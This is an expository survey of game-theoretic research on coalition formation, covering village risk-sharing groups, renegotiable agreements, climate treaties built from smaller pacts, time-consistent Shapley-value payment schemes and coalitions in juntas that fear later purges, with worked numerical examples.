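In a village without formal insurance, households with a good harvest often help those with a bad one. Households that leave such an arrangement can negotiate a new one among themselves. Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, ask how large a group can be when any subgroup can do this.

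Each villager has either a high or a low income in each period, independently of the others, and cannot save. Those with high incomes make payments to those with low incomes. A group is stable if it has a payment scheme that no stable smaller group of lucky villagers would rather leave. As with coalition-proofness, the definition starts with single villagers and works upwards. If $k$ of the $n$ members have a high income $h$ and each must pay $t_k$, the scheme must satisfy

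$$(1-\delta)\,u(h-t_k) + \delta\,v(n) \ge (1-\delta)\,u(h) + \delta\,v^*(s)$$

for every stable group size $s$ up to $k$. Here $u$ is the utility of consumption, $v(n)$ is a member's expected utility under the scheme, and $v^*(s)$ is the best expected utility in a stable group of size $s$.

If villagers could leave only one at a time, larger groups would be easier to sustain because they offer better insurance. But once subgroups can leave, there is a limit to the size of a stable group. For example, a group of 20 may provide most of the insurance that any group could. In a much larger group, whenever at least 20 members are lucky, they could leave together and lose little, so the group can ask them for only small payments. In a very large group, at least 20 members are almost always lucky, so payments are almost always small and the group provides hardly any insurance.

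Genicot and Ray calculate the gains for a village of ten with a discount factor of 0.83. Incomes are 3 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise. The table gives each group's gain from insurance as a percentage of what all ten would gain per person by always sharing equally:

| Group size | If only individuals can leave | If subgroups can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 38 |
| 4 | 61 | unstable |
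| 10 | 85 | unstable |

The best the village can do is split into three groups of three, with one person left over. The average gain is then 34 per cent, compared with 85 per cent if only individuals could leave.

Greater risk can make the groups even smaller. Genicot and Ray measure the need for insurance by how much more an extra unit of income is worth in a bad period than in a good one. In their example with three villagers, all three can insure one another at 72 per cent, and pairs are not yet stable. At 91 per cent, pairs are stable too, but they don't threaten the larger group. At 164 per cent, a pair offers enough insurance to break up the group of three. At 266 per cent, all three can stay together again.

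Part of the problem is that these schemes treat all lucky villagers alike. In another example, with incomes of about 3.1 and 1.9, only pairs are stable under equal treatment, but all three villagers can stay together under a different rule. If one is lucky, he pays 0.33, which the other two share. If two are lucky, they draw lots, and one pays 0.33 while the other pays 0.13. The one who pays less doesn't want to leave in a pair, and the one who pays more doesn't gain by leaving alone. As with the scapegoat, keeping one of the two from leaving is enough, but this scheme does it with a lower payment instead of a punishment.

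*Trust in Risk Sharing* (Cole, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the belief in future cooperation that any risk-sharing group relies on. More trust helps people form a group, but it also helps some of them leave and form another, so the groups that do form share less risk when trust is higher. The paper also finds that an efficient arrangement might require members to destroy some of their resources. A plausible reason is that people are less tempted to leave if every new group has to do the same.

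### What village data show

Informal insurance groups rarely if ever include a whole community, according to *Risk Pooling, Risk Preferences, and Social Networks*. Genicot and Ray cite studies of the rural Philippines, where gifts and loans circulate among friends and relatives, and of Pakistan's Punjab, where households exchange irrigation water within groups smaller than the community along a watercourse. But both studies attribute the groups' small size to the cost of forming and maintaining relationships, so small groups alone are weak evidence that larger ones would break up.

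*Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (2015) compares the theory with consumption data. If households can only leave individually, a village-sized group has to let lucky households keep more of their income so they don't leave, but it has no such reason to limit sharing with unlucky ones. The model therefore predicts that consumption responds differently to good and bad luck, but the data do not show the predicted difference. If households can leave together, the model predicts much smaller groups, in which consumption responds more evenly to good and bad luck, as it does in the data.

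This is better evidence, but it might not distinguish the threat of joint departure from other limits on group size, such as kinship, which might produce much the same consumption. A sharper test would be whether groups grow or shrink as incomes become riskier. Genicot and Ray argue that if kinship or the cost of relationships limits group size, greater risk should normally make groups larger, because insurance becomes more valuable. Shrinking groups would point to the threat of joint departure.

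## Does it help if binding agreements can be undone?

An agreement with an outside enforcer does not depend on promises and punishments. It may be permanent, it may bind until every signatory consents to a change, or it may allow any single member to end it. A binding agreement that the parties can later dissolve or replace is *reversible*.

The earlier example of two factories (firms 1 and 2) and a laundry (firm 3) shows the difference. Suppose firms 2 and 3 have signed an agreement that gives firm 2 \$10,000 and firm 3 \$26,000. Firm 1 earns \$3,000 alone, so the three firms earn \$39,000 in total, \$1,000 less than they could earn if all three cooperated.

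If the agreement is permanent, that \$1,000 is lost. If firms 2 and 3 can change it by mutual consent, they can bring in firm 1 and all three can share the extra \$1,000. If either can end it alone, firm 3 can instead leave and offer firm 1 a split of \$4,000 and \$27,000, which sends firm 2 back to the \$8,000 it earns alone.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that negotiations of this kind would always end efficiently. Ray (2006) puts the argument this way in *Binding Agreements II*: if the parties can make side payments, the outcome should maximise the total surplus, and bargaining power should affect only how they divide it. A right to reopen agreements seems to help, because the parties have a reason to renegotiate as long as they could still earn more.

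### Building a coalition in steps

In *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation*, Seidmann and Winter (1998) showed that, in one class of games, players who can keep bargaining after an agreement always end up in the grand coalition, whereas players who must leave the game after an agreement may stop at a smaller one.

Whether or not agreements can be undone, the grand coalition cannot form in one step if the core is empty, as it is for the three firms. Some pair would always rather sign first and admit the third firm later. Whichever pair signs, the three firms then earn \$39,000 in total. They go on to collect the last \$1,000 only if agreements are reversible, because otherwise the pair leaves with its earnings.

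Hyndman and Ray obtained a similar result for players who receive payoffs while they negotiate and need every signatory's consent to change an agreement. If a coalition's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do, the players must eventually settle on an efficient outcome, even if their strategies depend on the history of the negotiations.

The condition about outsiders matters because many agreements do affect them. A merger changes the prices that rival firms can charge, and a climate treaty benefits countries that never signed it. Economists call such effects *externalities*. Hyndman and Ray still proved a general efficiency result for three players with externalities, because each player has enough veto power. With four players, efficiency is no longer guaranteed, even though the agreements are just as binding.

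### Doing harm in order to be paid to stop

A group can use an externality as a bargaining tool. Gomes and Jehiel (2005), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, illustrate this with three legislators who can replace the current policy by majority vote as often as they like. In each period, a randomly chosen legislator may propose a new policy and offer payments to those whose votes she needs. The policies have these payoffs per period:

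| | Policy a | Policy b | Policy c | Policy d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legislator 1** | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| **Legislator 2** | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| **Legislator 3** | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.6 |

All three prefer policy d to everything else. If δ is below 0.46, they adopt it and keep it.

More patient legislators do not. Suppose they expected to return to d after any departure. Legislators 1 and 2 could then switch to policy a, which temporarily lowers their combined payoff from 3.2 to 2.5. Legislator 3's payoff falls from 1.6 to 0, so legislator 3 would pay a lot to restore d. Returning to d raises the three legislators' total payoff from 2.5 to 4.8, and with probability 2/3 legislator 1 or 2 makes the next proposal and can claim the whole gain of 2.3. The pair therefore expects an average of about 2.5 + (2/3) × 2.3 = 4.03 under policy a, compared with 3.2 from staying at d.

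Since every pair can do this, policy d cannot last. At δ = 0.9, the legislators cycle forever among a, b and c, each time picking the policy that most hurts whoever is left out. They never return to d, because the pair in control would risk becoming the victims of the next departure. Together they get 2.5 per period instead of 4.8.

Gomes and Jehiel trace the problem to the rule for leaving the efficient state. They call a state *negative-externality-free* if no group can move away from it, in one step or several, and leave someone whose consent it did not need worse off. If an efficient state has this property, patient players must end up there whoever makes the proposals. If none does, some assignment of the right to propose leads to an inefficient result. Policy d lacks the property because legislators 1 and 2 can abandon it without legislator 3. If leaving d required all three votes,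 the legislature would settle on it. (They do not recommend unanimity in general, since it can be very inefficient for other reasons.)

If the players are patient enough, where they start has no effect on where they end up, so a reformer who installed policy d without changing the voting rule would soon see the policy replaced.

Longer commitments would solve the problem, because legislators who could sign contracts about future votes would move to d at once and stay there. Contracts that cover only the current move would have the same effect if the proposer could threaten each person she approached separately with the move that would hurt that person most. Those threats stop working once the people she approaches can refuse together. The cycles therefore arise when nobody can commit for long and the recipients of an offer can collude, as is broadly true in most parliaments.

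Coalitions can cycle in the same way. In another of Gomes and Jehiel's examples, each of three players gets 1 if they all stay separate. If two of them form a coalition, they get 2 each and the third gets −2. (The example rules out the grand coalition by making it very costly.) Forming or dissolving a pair takes the consent of both members. Staying separate maximises the total, but any two players can do better at the third's expense. In the long run, patient players keep returning to each of the four arrangements.

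This looks inconsistent with Hyndman and Ray's result for three players, and side payments may explain the difference. If nobody could pay the pair to separate, its members would stay together at 2 each, the most either can get. That outcome is not Pareto-dominated, although the three players' payoffs add up to 1 less than they could. Once the players can pay each other, the outsider can pay the pair to separate, and another pair then has a reason to form.

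In Gomes and Jehiel's model, the grand coalition forms if it is efficient, because breaking it up requires everyone's consent. This leaves open what happens when one member can undo the final agreement, or when its terms depend on the smaller agreements that came before it.

### Agreements built on earlier agreements

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies agreements that can contain other agreements. In his main example, two countries may first link their carbon markets, and their bloc may later join a wider market. Everyone covered by a new agreement must sign it. They share the gain it creates, which they measure against what they were getting just before they signed.

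Ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement that contains it, because one of the parties to the larger agreement no longer exists. Heitzig considers two rules for who can end an agreement. The first requires the consent of everyone in the outermost agreement affected, while the second lets any single member of an agreement end it. He thinks the second is more realistic for sovereign states, since most treaties have a withdrawal clause.

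An example with three countries shows why the order of signing matters. Each unit by which a country cuts its emissions benefits every country by 1, and cutting $q$ units costs $q^2/2$. A country on its own cuts 1 unit. Two countries that coordinate cut 2 each, and three cut 3 each. With equal shares of each gain, the payoffs are as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
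| A and B agree | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| All three agree at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All three agree after A and B | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

If A and B sign first, C benefits from their cuts without doing more itself, so it negotiates from a payoff of 4.5. The final step adds 3 to the total payoff, 1 for each country, so C ends up with 5.5 instead of 4.5, and A and B end up with 4 each. Every country wants the global agreement, but each would like the other two to start without it.

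### Once everyone has signed

If full coordination gives the highest total payoff, any global agreement that the players reach in this model is permanent, for every discount factor and under both rules for ending agreements.

If ending the agreement takes everyone's consent, the players have no common reason to end it. They already share the highest possible total, so no other path can make all of them better off.

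Now suppose a single member can end an agreement. A might want to end its earlier pact with B, which would also end the global agreement. But A could have ended that pact just before signing the global agreement, with the same result, and would have done so if it preferred that result. Ending only the global agreement would return everyone to the situation they had just chosen to leave.

This argument depends on the rule that one departure ends the whole agreement. Suppose B and C signed first, so that C gets 4 in the global agreement. C gets 3 if it ends the global agreement, and 2.5 if it also ends its pact with B. But if C could leave while A and B kept coordinating, it would get 4.5. Heitzig does not analyse this kind of withdrawal, although the other members of a real treaty usually carry on when one leaves.

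### Getting everyone to sign

The global agreement may still never form. Heitzig proves that if it doesn't, the players must keep making and breaking smaller agreements forever. Under the single-member rule, this proof also assumes that certain exact ties do not occur. He gives several conditions that rule out such a cycle.

One is impatience. If every agreement benefits its members directly, players with a low enough discount factor δ never end one, so they keep merging until a single agreement includes everyone. This guarantee is weak, because for the three countries his formula requires δ to be below about 0.08.

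Having only three players is also enough, at any discount factor. Players can move from one pair to another only by dissolving the first, and whoever dissolves it must have helped to form it. A player cannot gain both from forming a pair and from dissolving it, so the three countries eventually reach a global agreement, however much each would like to join last.

With more players, the global agreement forms if every player prefers her worst outcome under it to her best outcome under any other arrangement. The three countries do not meet this condition because a country gets only 4 in the global agreement if it signed early, but 4.5 if it stays out while the other two form a pair. Heitzig fully proves the result only when ending an agreement takes everyone's consent. When a single member can end an agreement, he could not rule out that players would refuse to sign because they expect someone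 to dissolve the global agreement immediately.

### Four players who go round in circles

Heitzig found a four-player game in which none of these conditions holds. C and D start with 240 between them. If A and B sign a pact, they take the 240. If C and D then sign one, they take it back. But if only C and D have a pact, the money disappears. A global agreement is worth 256, and the four players equally share the gain from signing it.

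The next table lists payoffs for A, B, C and D in that order. The expected averages assume that δ is 1/2 and that the players move from each row to the next, and from the last row back to the first.

| Pacts in force | Payoff now | Expected average | Payoff if all four sign now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 112, 128 | 32, 32, 75.2, 84.8 | 4, 4, 116, 132 |
| A with B | 120, 120, 0, 0 | 64, 64, 38.4, 41.6 | 124, 124, 4, 4 |
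| A with B, C with D | 0, 0, 120, 120 | 8, 8, 76.8, 83.2 | 4, 4, 124, 124 |
| C with D | 0, 0, −8, 8 | 16, 16, 33.6, 46.4 | 64, 64, 56, 72 |

When there are no pacts, A and B refuse a global agreement because it would give them 4 forever, while they expect 32 from the cycle. They sign their own pact instead. C and D then refuse a global agreement for the same reason and sign theirs. Next, A and B dissolve their pact. They lose nothing by doing so, since they are getting 0 anyway, and it lets them start again later. In the last row, all four would gain by signing, but C and D can do even better by dissolving their pact, because they expect 75.2 and 84.8 once they are back at the start.

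On average, the cycle produces 180 per period instead of 256. Each player would gladly join *some* global agreement. A and B would like the one that pays them 124 each, but they can sign it only while C and D have nothing, and C and D would then get 4. In the first three rows, the veto comes from the pair that the current terms disfavour. (Heitzig's introduction attributes it to whoever currently holds the rent, which does not match his example.)

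### Does the cycle survive a stricter definition?

The cycle depends on an early definition of a worthwhile move, which compared the move only with the player's prospects in the current situation and did not count staying put as a move. Heitzig now requires a move to be at least as good, for everyone whose consent it needs, as what they would otherwise get from the negotiation. Any player may also propose to adjourn for a period. He shows that a bargaining procedure with proposals, amendments and a unanimous final vote leads to these requirements.

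Under the new definition, the players cannot go round the cycle on a fixed schedule. C and D do well when no pacts are in force and lose when A and B sign, so whenever it is C's or D's turn to propose, that player will adjourn and keep their money for another period. The same reasoning applies to any cycle, since each player's prospects must fall at some point in it, and she would rather wait then.

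That leaves cycles with random timing, which Heitzig says he can neither construct nor rule out. His own example looks like a good candidate. Suppose δ stays at 1/2, ending an agreement requires everyone's consent, and the pair that is doing well adjourns half the time in each of the first three rows. If A and B refuse the global agreement in the first row, they now expect about 54 each, still far more than 4. In the second row, C and D expect 62 and 65 by refusing, compared with 4. In the third, A and B expect 9, compared with 4, and in the fourth, C and D expect 85 and 96, compared with 56 and 72.

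So somebody still refuses in every row, and no other move out of the cycle meets the new requirements either. A complete proof would also need to specify what the players do in every situation outside the cycle. But the calculation suggests that a global agreement can fail to form under the new definition too, at least at moderate discount factors.

Heitzig's simulations support the opposite conclusion. In them, any member can end an agreement, and players who sometimes make mistakes spend up to 18 per cent of their time in the cycle. This share falls almost to zero as the mistakes become rarer. The simulations do not cover the case in which everyone must consent to ending an agreement.

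The change of definition also affects Heitzig's claim that the loss from never reaching a global agreement can be any multiple of the smallest gain such an agreement would bring. He computed this result from the four-player cycle, so it needs a new proof as well, although his summary of the paper marks only the cycle as dependent on the old definition.

Even under the old definition, such cycles seem to require unusual payoffs. Heitzig tried several hundred sets of parameters in each of two standard models, one of contributions to a public good and one of competing producers. In every equilibrium he found, all four players ended up in one agreement.

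Some players delayed full cooperation. In one example with four producers, the least efficient firm earns 2.28 if nobody cooperates and 4.31 if all four form a cartel at once. If the other three form a cartel first, it earns 4.33 while it waits and 4.97 after it joins. The full cartel still forms within two steps.

### Sharing the long-run gain

So far, the members of a new agreement have divided the gain it brings in the current period. They could instead use side payments to divide the gain in their long-run expected payoffs. If every agreement is then jointly worthwhile for its members in the long run, nobody wants to end one. The global agreement forms after at most $n-1$ signings among $n$ players, whichever rule applies and however patient they are.

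However, some agreements may not be worthwhile in this sense. In a version of the four-player cycle with long-run sharing, the pact between A and B does not lower their per-period payoffs in the third row, but it lowers their long-run payoffs because of what happens next. The global agreement would benefit all four players equally at every point in the cycle, yet under the old definition they never sign it, because in each row the pair whose turn it is to move prefers the next step of the cycle.

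Long-run sharing makes patience an advantage. If ending an agreement requires everyone's consent, very patient players can avoid the global agreement forever only if their payoffs differ enormously from one period to the next, or if they take ever longer to complete the cycle. In the first case, the differences must grow at least in proportion to $1/(1-\delta)$. Heitzig places no limit on side payments. He notes that without side payments, a global agreement would still last once formed, but many of the guarantees that one will form would no longer hold.

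### Faster negotiations

If the players share only current gains, patience makes the problem harder. The group loses $(1-\delta)$ times the shortfall in its total payoff for each additional period without a global agreement. As δ approaches 1, this loss approaches zero, so a player loses almost nothing by holding out for better terms.

The discount factor depends on how quickly the parties can negotiate, as well as on how much they care about the future. Heitzig writes it as

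$$\delta = (1-\beta)\,e^{-\rho\,\Delta t},$$

where ρ is the rate at which the players discount the future, Δt is the time between rounds, and β is the probability that the negotiations collapse in any one round. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year and with no risk of collapse, δ is about 0.95 for annual rounds. For rounds one minute apart, it is less than 1 by only about one part in ten million. Heitzig concludes that automated negotiators, which could respond to each other within seconds, would be in the most demanding case, with δ close to 1.

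He has no example of failure when the discount factor is close to 1. The four-player cycle existed for discount factors up to 0.75, but at 0.8 and above the same payoffs led to an equilibrium in which the players reach global agreements. His searches in the two economic models went up to 0.99 without finding a cycle. However, there is no proof that the global agreement forms near 1, particularly if any member can end an agreement and the players share only current gains.

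For δ to approach 1, negotiators must be fast and the risk of collapse per round must also shrink, although Heitzig writes as if speed alone were enough. If every round carries a 1 per cent risk that the talks break down for good, δ cannot exceed 0.99, however fast the negotiators are.

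## How should joint gains be paid out so that nobody reopens the deal?

Signatories will want to reopen an agreement once its terms give them less than a new negotiation would. This can happen even if everyone has kept to the plan and nothing unexpected has occurred. The mathematician Leon Petrosyan (also spelled Petrosjan) raised the problem in the 1970s.

Suppose a ski shop and a surf shop join forces for a year. Alone, the ski shop would earn 4 in winter and nothing in summer, while the surf shop would earn nothing in winter and 2 in summer. By sharing staff and premises, they can together earn 6 in winter and 4 in summer. They agree that each shop gets what it would earn alone plus half the gain from cooperating. Over the year they earn 10 instead of 6, a gain of 4, so the ski shop should get 4 + 2 = 6 and the surf shop 2 + 2 = 4.

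The surf shop is next to the ski lift, so it collects 4 of the winter's earnings and the ski shop collects 2. If both keep what they collect, the surf shop has its full share of 4 by spring, and all 4 of the summer's earnings should go to the ski shop. The surf shop would then work all summer for nothing, although it could earn 2 alone. Applying the shops' rule to the summer by itself would give the surf shop 3 and the ski shop 1, so the surf shop asks to reopen the deal.

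The shops can avoid this by changing when they pay each other. If the surf shop hands over 3 of its winter takings, the ski shop gets 5 in winter and the surf shop gets 1. Adding the summer shares of 1 and 3 brings the totals to 6 and 4, so renegotiating in spring under the same rule would change nothing.

A *time-consistent allocation* is a division of joint gains that the same sharing rule would still prescribe at every later date on the agreed path. Parilina and Zaccour (2021), in *Payment schemes for sustaining cooperation in dynamic games*, note that the term often means only that each player always does at least as well by continuing to cooperate as by ending the cooperation. Winter payments of 4 and 2 would pass this weaker test, because they leave the surf shop 2 for the summer, as much as it could earn alone. But under the shops' rule, the surf shop could still claim 3.

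How joint gains are paid out matters even when the parties have signed a contract. *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2007) points to the number of spouses, business partners and countries that end up in court over supposedly binding agreements.

### The Shapley value

With more than two players, a sharing rule also has to take account of what each smaller group could earn. The most common choice in this literature is the *Shapley value*. Imagine that the players join the group one at a time in a random order, and each gets the amount she adds to the group's earnings when she joins. Her Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is what coalition $S$ can earn and there are $n$ players, then

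$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that the members of $S$, and nobody else, have joined before player $i$. The ski shop adds 4 if it joins first and 10 − 2 = 8 if it joins second, so its value is 6, as before.

In the example of two factories and a laundry, firm 1 adds \$3,000 if it joins first, \$7,000 if it joins second and \$4,000 if it joins last. The Shapley value pays it the average, about \$4,667. By the same calculation, firm 2 gets about \$9,667 and firm 3 about \$25,667. The Shapley value gives a single division even though the core is empty, but it can't keep the three firms together, because firms 2 and 3 would still earn more as a pair.

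### The payment rule

Let $\phi_i(t)$ be player $i$'s entitlement at date $t$, meaning the amount that the sharing rule gives her for the rest of the game if everyone has kept to the plan so far. She should then receive

$$\beta_i(t) = \phi_i(t) - \delta\,\phi_i(t+1),$$

her current entitlement minus the discounted value of the next one. Parilina and Zaccour trace the idea to a 1979 paper by Petrosyan and Danilov. Its technical name is an *imputation distribution procedure*, where an imputation is a division that pays out everything the group earns and gives each player at least what she could get alone.

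The discounted payments add up to

$$[\phi_i(0) - \delta\phi_i(1)] + \delta[\phi_i(1) - \delta\phi_i(2)] + \dots = \phi_i(0),$$

because each later entitlement appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same cancellation from date $t$ onwards leaves $\phi_i(t)$, so a player who stops to recalculate always finds that the remaining payments equal her entitlement. The payments in each period also add up to what the group earns in that period, so the group doesn't have to borrow or save.

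In continuous time, let $r$ be the discount rate. Over a short interval $h$, the discount factor is about $1 - rh$, and the rule gives

$$\phi_i(t) - (1-rh)\,\phi_i(t+h) \approx h\left[r\,\phi_i(t) - \frac{d\phi_i(t)}{dt}\right].$$

The rate of payment is therefore $r$ times the entitlement, minus the entitlement's rate of change. Yeung, Petrosyan and colleagues describe this in *The detalization of the irrational behavior proof condition* as interest minus the change in the amount outstanding. For example, if a bank balance of 100 earns 5 per cent a year and should fall to 98 by the end of the year, the owner can withdraw about 7.

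The rule extends to *stochastic games*, in which chance also affects what happens next. Each player receives her current entitlement minus the discounted average of her possible next entitlements. Suppose a sunny summer would entitle the shops to 1 and 5, and a rainy one to 1 and 1. If both are equally likely, the averages are 1 and 3, so the winter payments are still 5 and 1. The surf shop bears the risk of rain but has no reason to reopen the deal whatever the weather.

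### Paying for a pollution treaty

In a *differential game*, players act continuously, and their actions determine how fast some shared quantity grows or shrinks. Petrosjan and Zaccour (2003), in *Time-consistent Shapley value allocation of pollution cost reduction*, applied the payment rule to countries that emit a pollutant which accumulates. Benchekroun and Taherkhani (2013), in *Adaptation and the Allocation of Pollution Reduction Costs*, use the same kind of model. The stock of pollution $P$ changes at the rate

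$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \sum_i e_i - \mu P,$$

where $e_i$ is country $i$'s emissions and μ is the rate at which the pollutant breaks down. Each country bears the cost of its own cuts, which rises with the square of the amount cut, and damage in proportion to the stock.

In a simple example, three countries, A, B and C, each emit 10 units a year if they do nothing. Cutting $q$ units costs $q^2/2$. Each unit of pollution in the air does annual damage of 0.1 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.3 to C. The pollutant breaks down at 5 per cent a year, and the countries discount the future at 5 per cent. A unit emitted today therefore costs A a total of 0.1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 1, and it costs B 2 and C 3.

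Countries that act alone cut until the last unit costs as much as the damage it spares them, so A cuts 1 unit, B cuts 2 and C cuts 3. If they cooperate, they count the damage to all three, which is 6 per unit, and each cuts 6. The additional 12 units prevent 72 a year in damage and cost 47, for a gain of 25. Without transfers, A would lose 5.5 a year, because it would save 12 in damage but spend 17.5 more on cuts. B would gain 8 and C would gain 22.5.

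To find the Shapley value, we also need to know what each pair could gain while the third country acts alone. A and B could gain 2.5 a year, A and C could gain 5, and B and C could gain 6.5. The Shapley value gives A about 7.4 of the total gain, B 8.2 and C 9.4. To reach these shares, C pays about 13.1 a year, of which A receives 12.9 and B 0.2.

The payment rule keeps transfers between countries the same every year. Because damage is proportional to the stock of pollution, the gain from cooperating does not depend on how much has already built up. If the countries were identical, each would bear its own costs.

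Suppose C instead paid A the whole amount, about 258, at the start. A would receive the same total value, but from then on it would lose 5.5 a year by making the agreed cuts and receive no further payments, so it would soon want new terms.

These shares depend on what we assume a smaller coalition would do. *A Pollution Control Problem for the Aluminum Production in Eastern Siberia* (2020) calculates Shapley values for polluting firms on a different assumption, that a coalition's members make the same choices as they would if everyone cooperated, while outsiders act as they would alone. For the three countries, this means that A would cut 6 units even without partners, which makes its alternative to the treaty look much worse. A's share of the gain falls to 3.5, B's is 8 and C's rises to 13.5. Parilina and Zaccour point out that the choice of assumption itself becomes a matter for negotiation.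 There are also many coalition values to calculate, 310 for a game with five players and ten stages.

The Shapley value can also cause resentment over sea walls and other protection against pollution. Benchekroun and Taherkhani prove that when damage falls in only one country, that country's costs fall and every other country's rise. Suppose the stock starts at 480, the level at which it would settle without a treaty, and C reduces its annual damage per unit from 0.3 to 0.2. C saves the equivalent of 45 a year, while A's costs rise by 3.25 and B's by 4.25, because C now gains less from the others' cuts and so pays less towards them. Some countries can lose even when damage falls by the same amount everywhere.

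*Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* (Wu, Tur and Ye, 2025) relaxes other assumptions by letting the environment break down pollution faster in one season than in the other, and by having one of the three players ignore the damage entirely. That player emits as much as it can unless it forms a coalition with at least one of the others. Pollution settles into a cycle that repeats every year, and the payments vary with the season.

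*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* drops the assumption that every country signs. Countries join or leave a treaty one at a time, and each receives the change in the members' joint payoff when it joins or leaves, averaged over the possible sequences of moves. If all the countries eventually join and every order is equally likely, this allocation is the Shapley value. If only B and C join, and either is equally likely to go first, they split their gain of 6.5 equally. In the paper's own example, making countries pay to leave can produce a larger stable treaty.

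### If the parties change the division later

Players may agree only that the division should be in the core, without choosing which one in advance. In the shops example, the ski shop gets between 4 and 8 of the 10 in the core for the whole year, and between 0 and 2 of the 4 in the core for the summer.

If the core of the remaining game is non-empty at every date, the players can choose a division from each core and apply the payment rule to it, so that no coalition ever gains by leaving. According to Benchekroun and Taherkhani, Germain and colleagues designed transfers of this kind in 2003 for a pollution game in which countries reconsider cooperation in every period. If the core is empty at some date, earlier payments can't help, because they don't change what a coalition could earn by leaving then.

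Petrosyan later proposed a stricter requirement, *strong time consistency*. If the shops replace their planned summer division with another from the summer's core, their totals for the year must still be in the core for the whole year. With winter payments of 5 and 1, the ski shop ends up with between 5 and 7, so the requirement holds. If the ski shop instead got 7 in winter and the surf shop paid in 1, the ski shop could end up with 9, leaving the surf shop with 1 for the year, less than the 2 it could have earned alone.

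The partnership might also collapse in spring. Yeung (2006), in *An Irrational-Behavior-Proof Condition In Cooperative Differential Games*, was concerned with players who might act irrationally to extort more once cooperation is under way. His condition is that a player should never end up worse off for having cooperated, even if the agreement breaks down at some later date $t$. If $w_i(t)$ is what player $i$ would get from date $t$ onwards without cooperation, this means

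$$\sum_{s=0}^{t-1} \delta^s \beta_i(s) + \delta^t w_i(t) \ge w_i(0).$$

Suppose the ski shop is paid 5 in winter and the surf shop is paid 1. If the deal breaks down in spring, the ski shop ends up with 5 + 0 = 5, more than the 4 it would have earned alone. The surf shop ends up with 1 + 2 = 3, more than the 2 it would have earned alone. For two players, Yeung's condition is equivalent to strong time consistency of the core, because the worst either player can get in the later core is what it would earn alone.

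Neither test can always be passed. Suppose each shop would earn 2 per season alone. If they cooperate, they close for the winter to build a larger shop, then earn 10 together in summer. An equal split gives each of them 5, and renegotiating in spring would give the same result, so the plan is time-consistent. But if they stop cooperating in spring and earn 2 each in summer, each ends the year with 2 instead of the 4 it would have earned alone. No payment schedule can protect both shops from this loss, because there are no winter earnings to share.

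Yeung and colleagues extended the condition to groups that stay together after a wider agreement breaks down. They showed that it holds in Petrosjan and Zaccour's pollution game when the countries are identical. For a group of $k$ out of $n$ countries, the condition reduces to $(n-k)(n+k-2) \ge 0$, which is always true.

### Who makes the players pay?

If the surf shop hands over 3 in winter, it has no reason to reopen the deal in spring. But it can earn more by keeping its full winter takings of 4. Even if the ski shop then ends the partnership, the surf shop can earn another 2 alone in summer, for a total of 6 instead of 4. The shops therefore need a binding contract, or a joint account that receives all the takings before either shop has access to them. Parilina and Zaccour note that the payment rule does not, in general, deter individual players from breaking an agreement.

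One proposal is to hold back part of the early earnings and pay it out near the end. Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma twice, with the usual payoffs of 2 each for cooperating and 3 for defecting alone. Without a deposit, both defect in both rounds. Now suppose each player deposits 1 of the 2 she earns in the first round and gets it back only if she cooperates in the second. Cooperating in the second round then earns her 2 + 1 = 3, as much as defecting. A player who defects in the first round gets 3 and nothing afterwards, compared with 4 from cooperating throughout. Like the refundable deposits for treaties, the scheme needs a trusted party to hold the money.

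Some players may have to pay in more than they earn in some periods. Suppose the shops earn 4 in winter and 6 in summer, and the winter's work brings the surf shop enough new customers to earn 4 alone in summer instead of 2. At the start of the year, the rule still gives the ski shop 6 and the surf shop 4. But in spring it would give the surf shop 5 of the summer's 6. The surf shop must therefore give up all its winter takings and pay in another 1, which compensates the ski shop in advance for the surf shop's stronger bargaining position. Such advance payments could also solve the hold-up problem between a supplier and its only large customer, provided whoever gains the stronger position has the cash.

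Finally, the rule covers only the agreed path. If a country emits more than it promised, the stock of pollution will be higher than planned, and entitlements calculated for the planned stock may no longer be correct. The fixed transfers among A, B and C avoid this problem, but they don't punish anyone. If A skips its cuts for a year and the transfers continue, it saves 18 and suffers about 6 in extra damage, which leaves it about 12 ahead, while B and C suffer about 30. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Petrosjan and Zaccour rely on the threat that all countries will go back to acting alone after a violation. That would cost A 7.4 a year, but it would cost B and C a combined 17.6, so they would have a strong reason to take A back.

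## Which ruling coalitions survive when members expect later purges?

A payment schedule works only if somebody can enforce it. Some military juntas last even though their members usually have nobody to appeal to. Any group of members that is strong enough can take everything and expel the others. A promise not to do so means little, because the people with a reason to punish the group for breaking it would be gone.

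In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin argue that ruling coalitions can survive because a member will refuse to join a purge if he expects to be a victim of the next one. They published the work in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, such as soldiers or votes, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers. A group within the ruling coalition can expel everyone else if it holds more than a share α of the coalition's total power (1/2 under majority rule). Expelled members never return, and the survivors can then purge one another under the same rule. When the purges end, the remaining members, called the *ultimate ruling coalition*, divide a prize in proportion to their power, and those expelled earlier get nothing.

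In a coalition of three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 (called Three, Four and Five), any two have more than half the total power of 12 and could expel the third. But if Three helps Four expel Five, Four will have 4 of the remaining 7 and can then expel Three. Three would refuse to join Five for the same reason, and so would Four, so all three stay.

Under majority rule, a pair is unstable unless its members are equally powerful, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power. This instability protects the third member of a trio, since removing that member would leave such a pair. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

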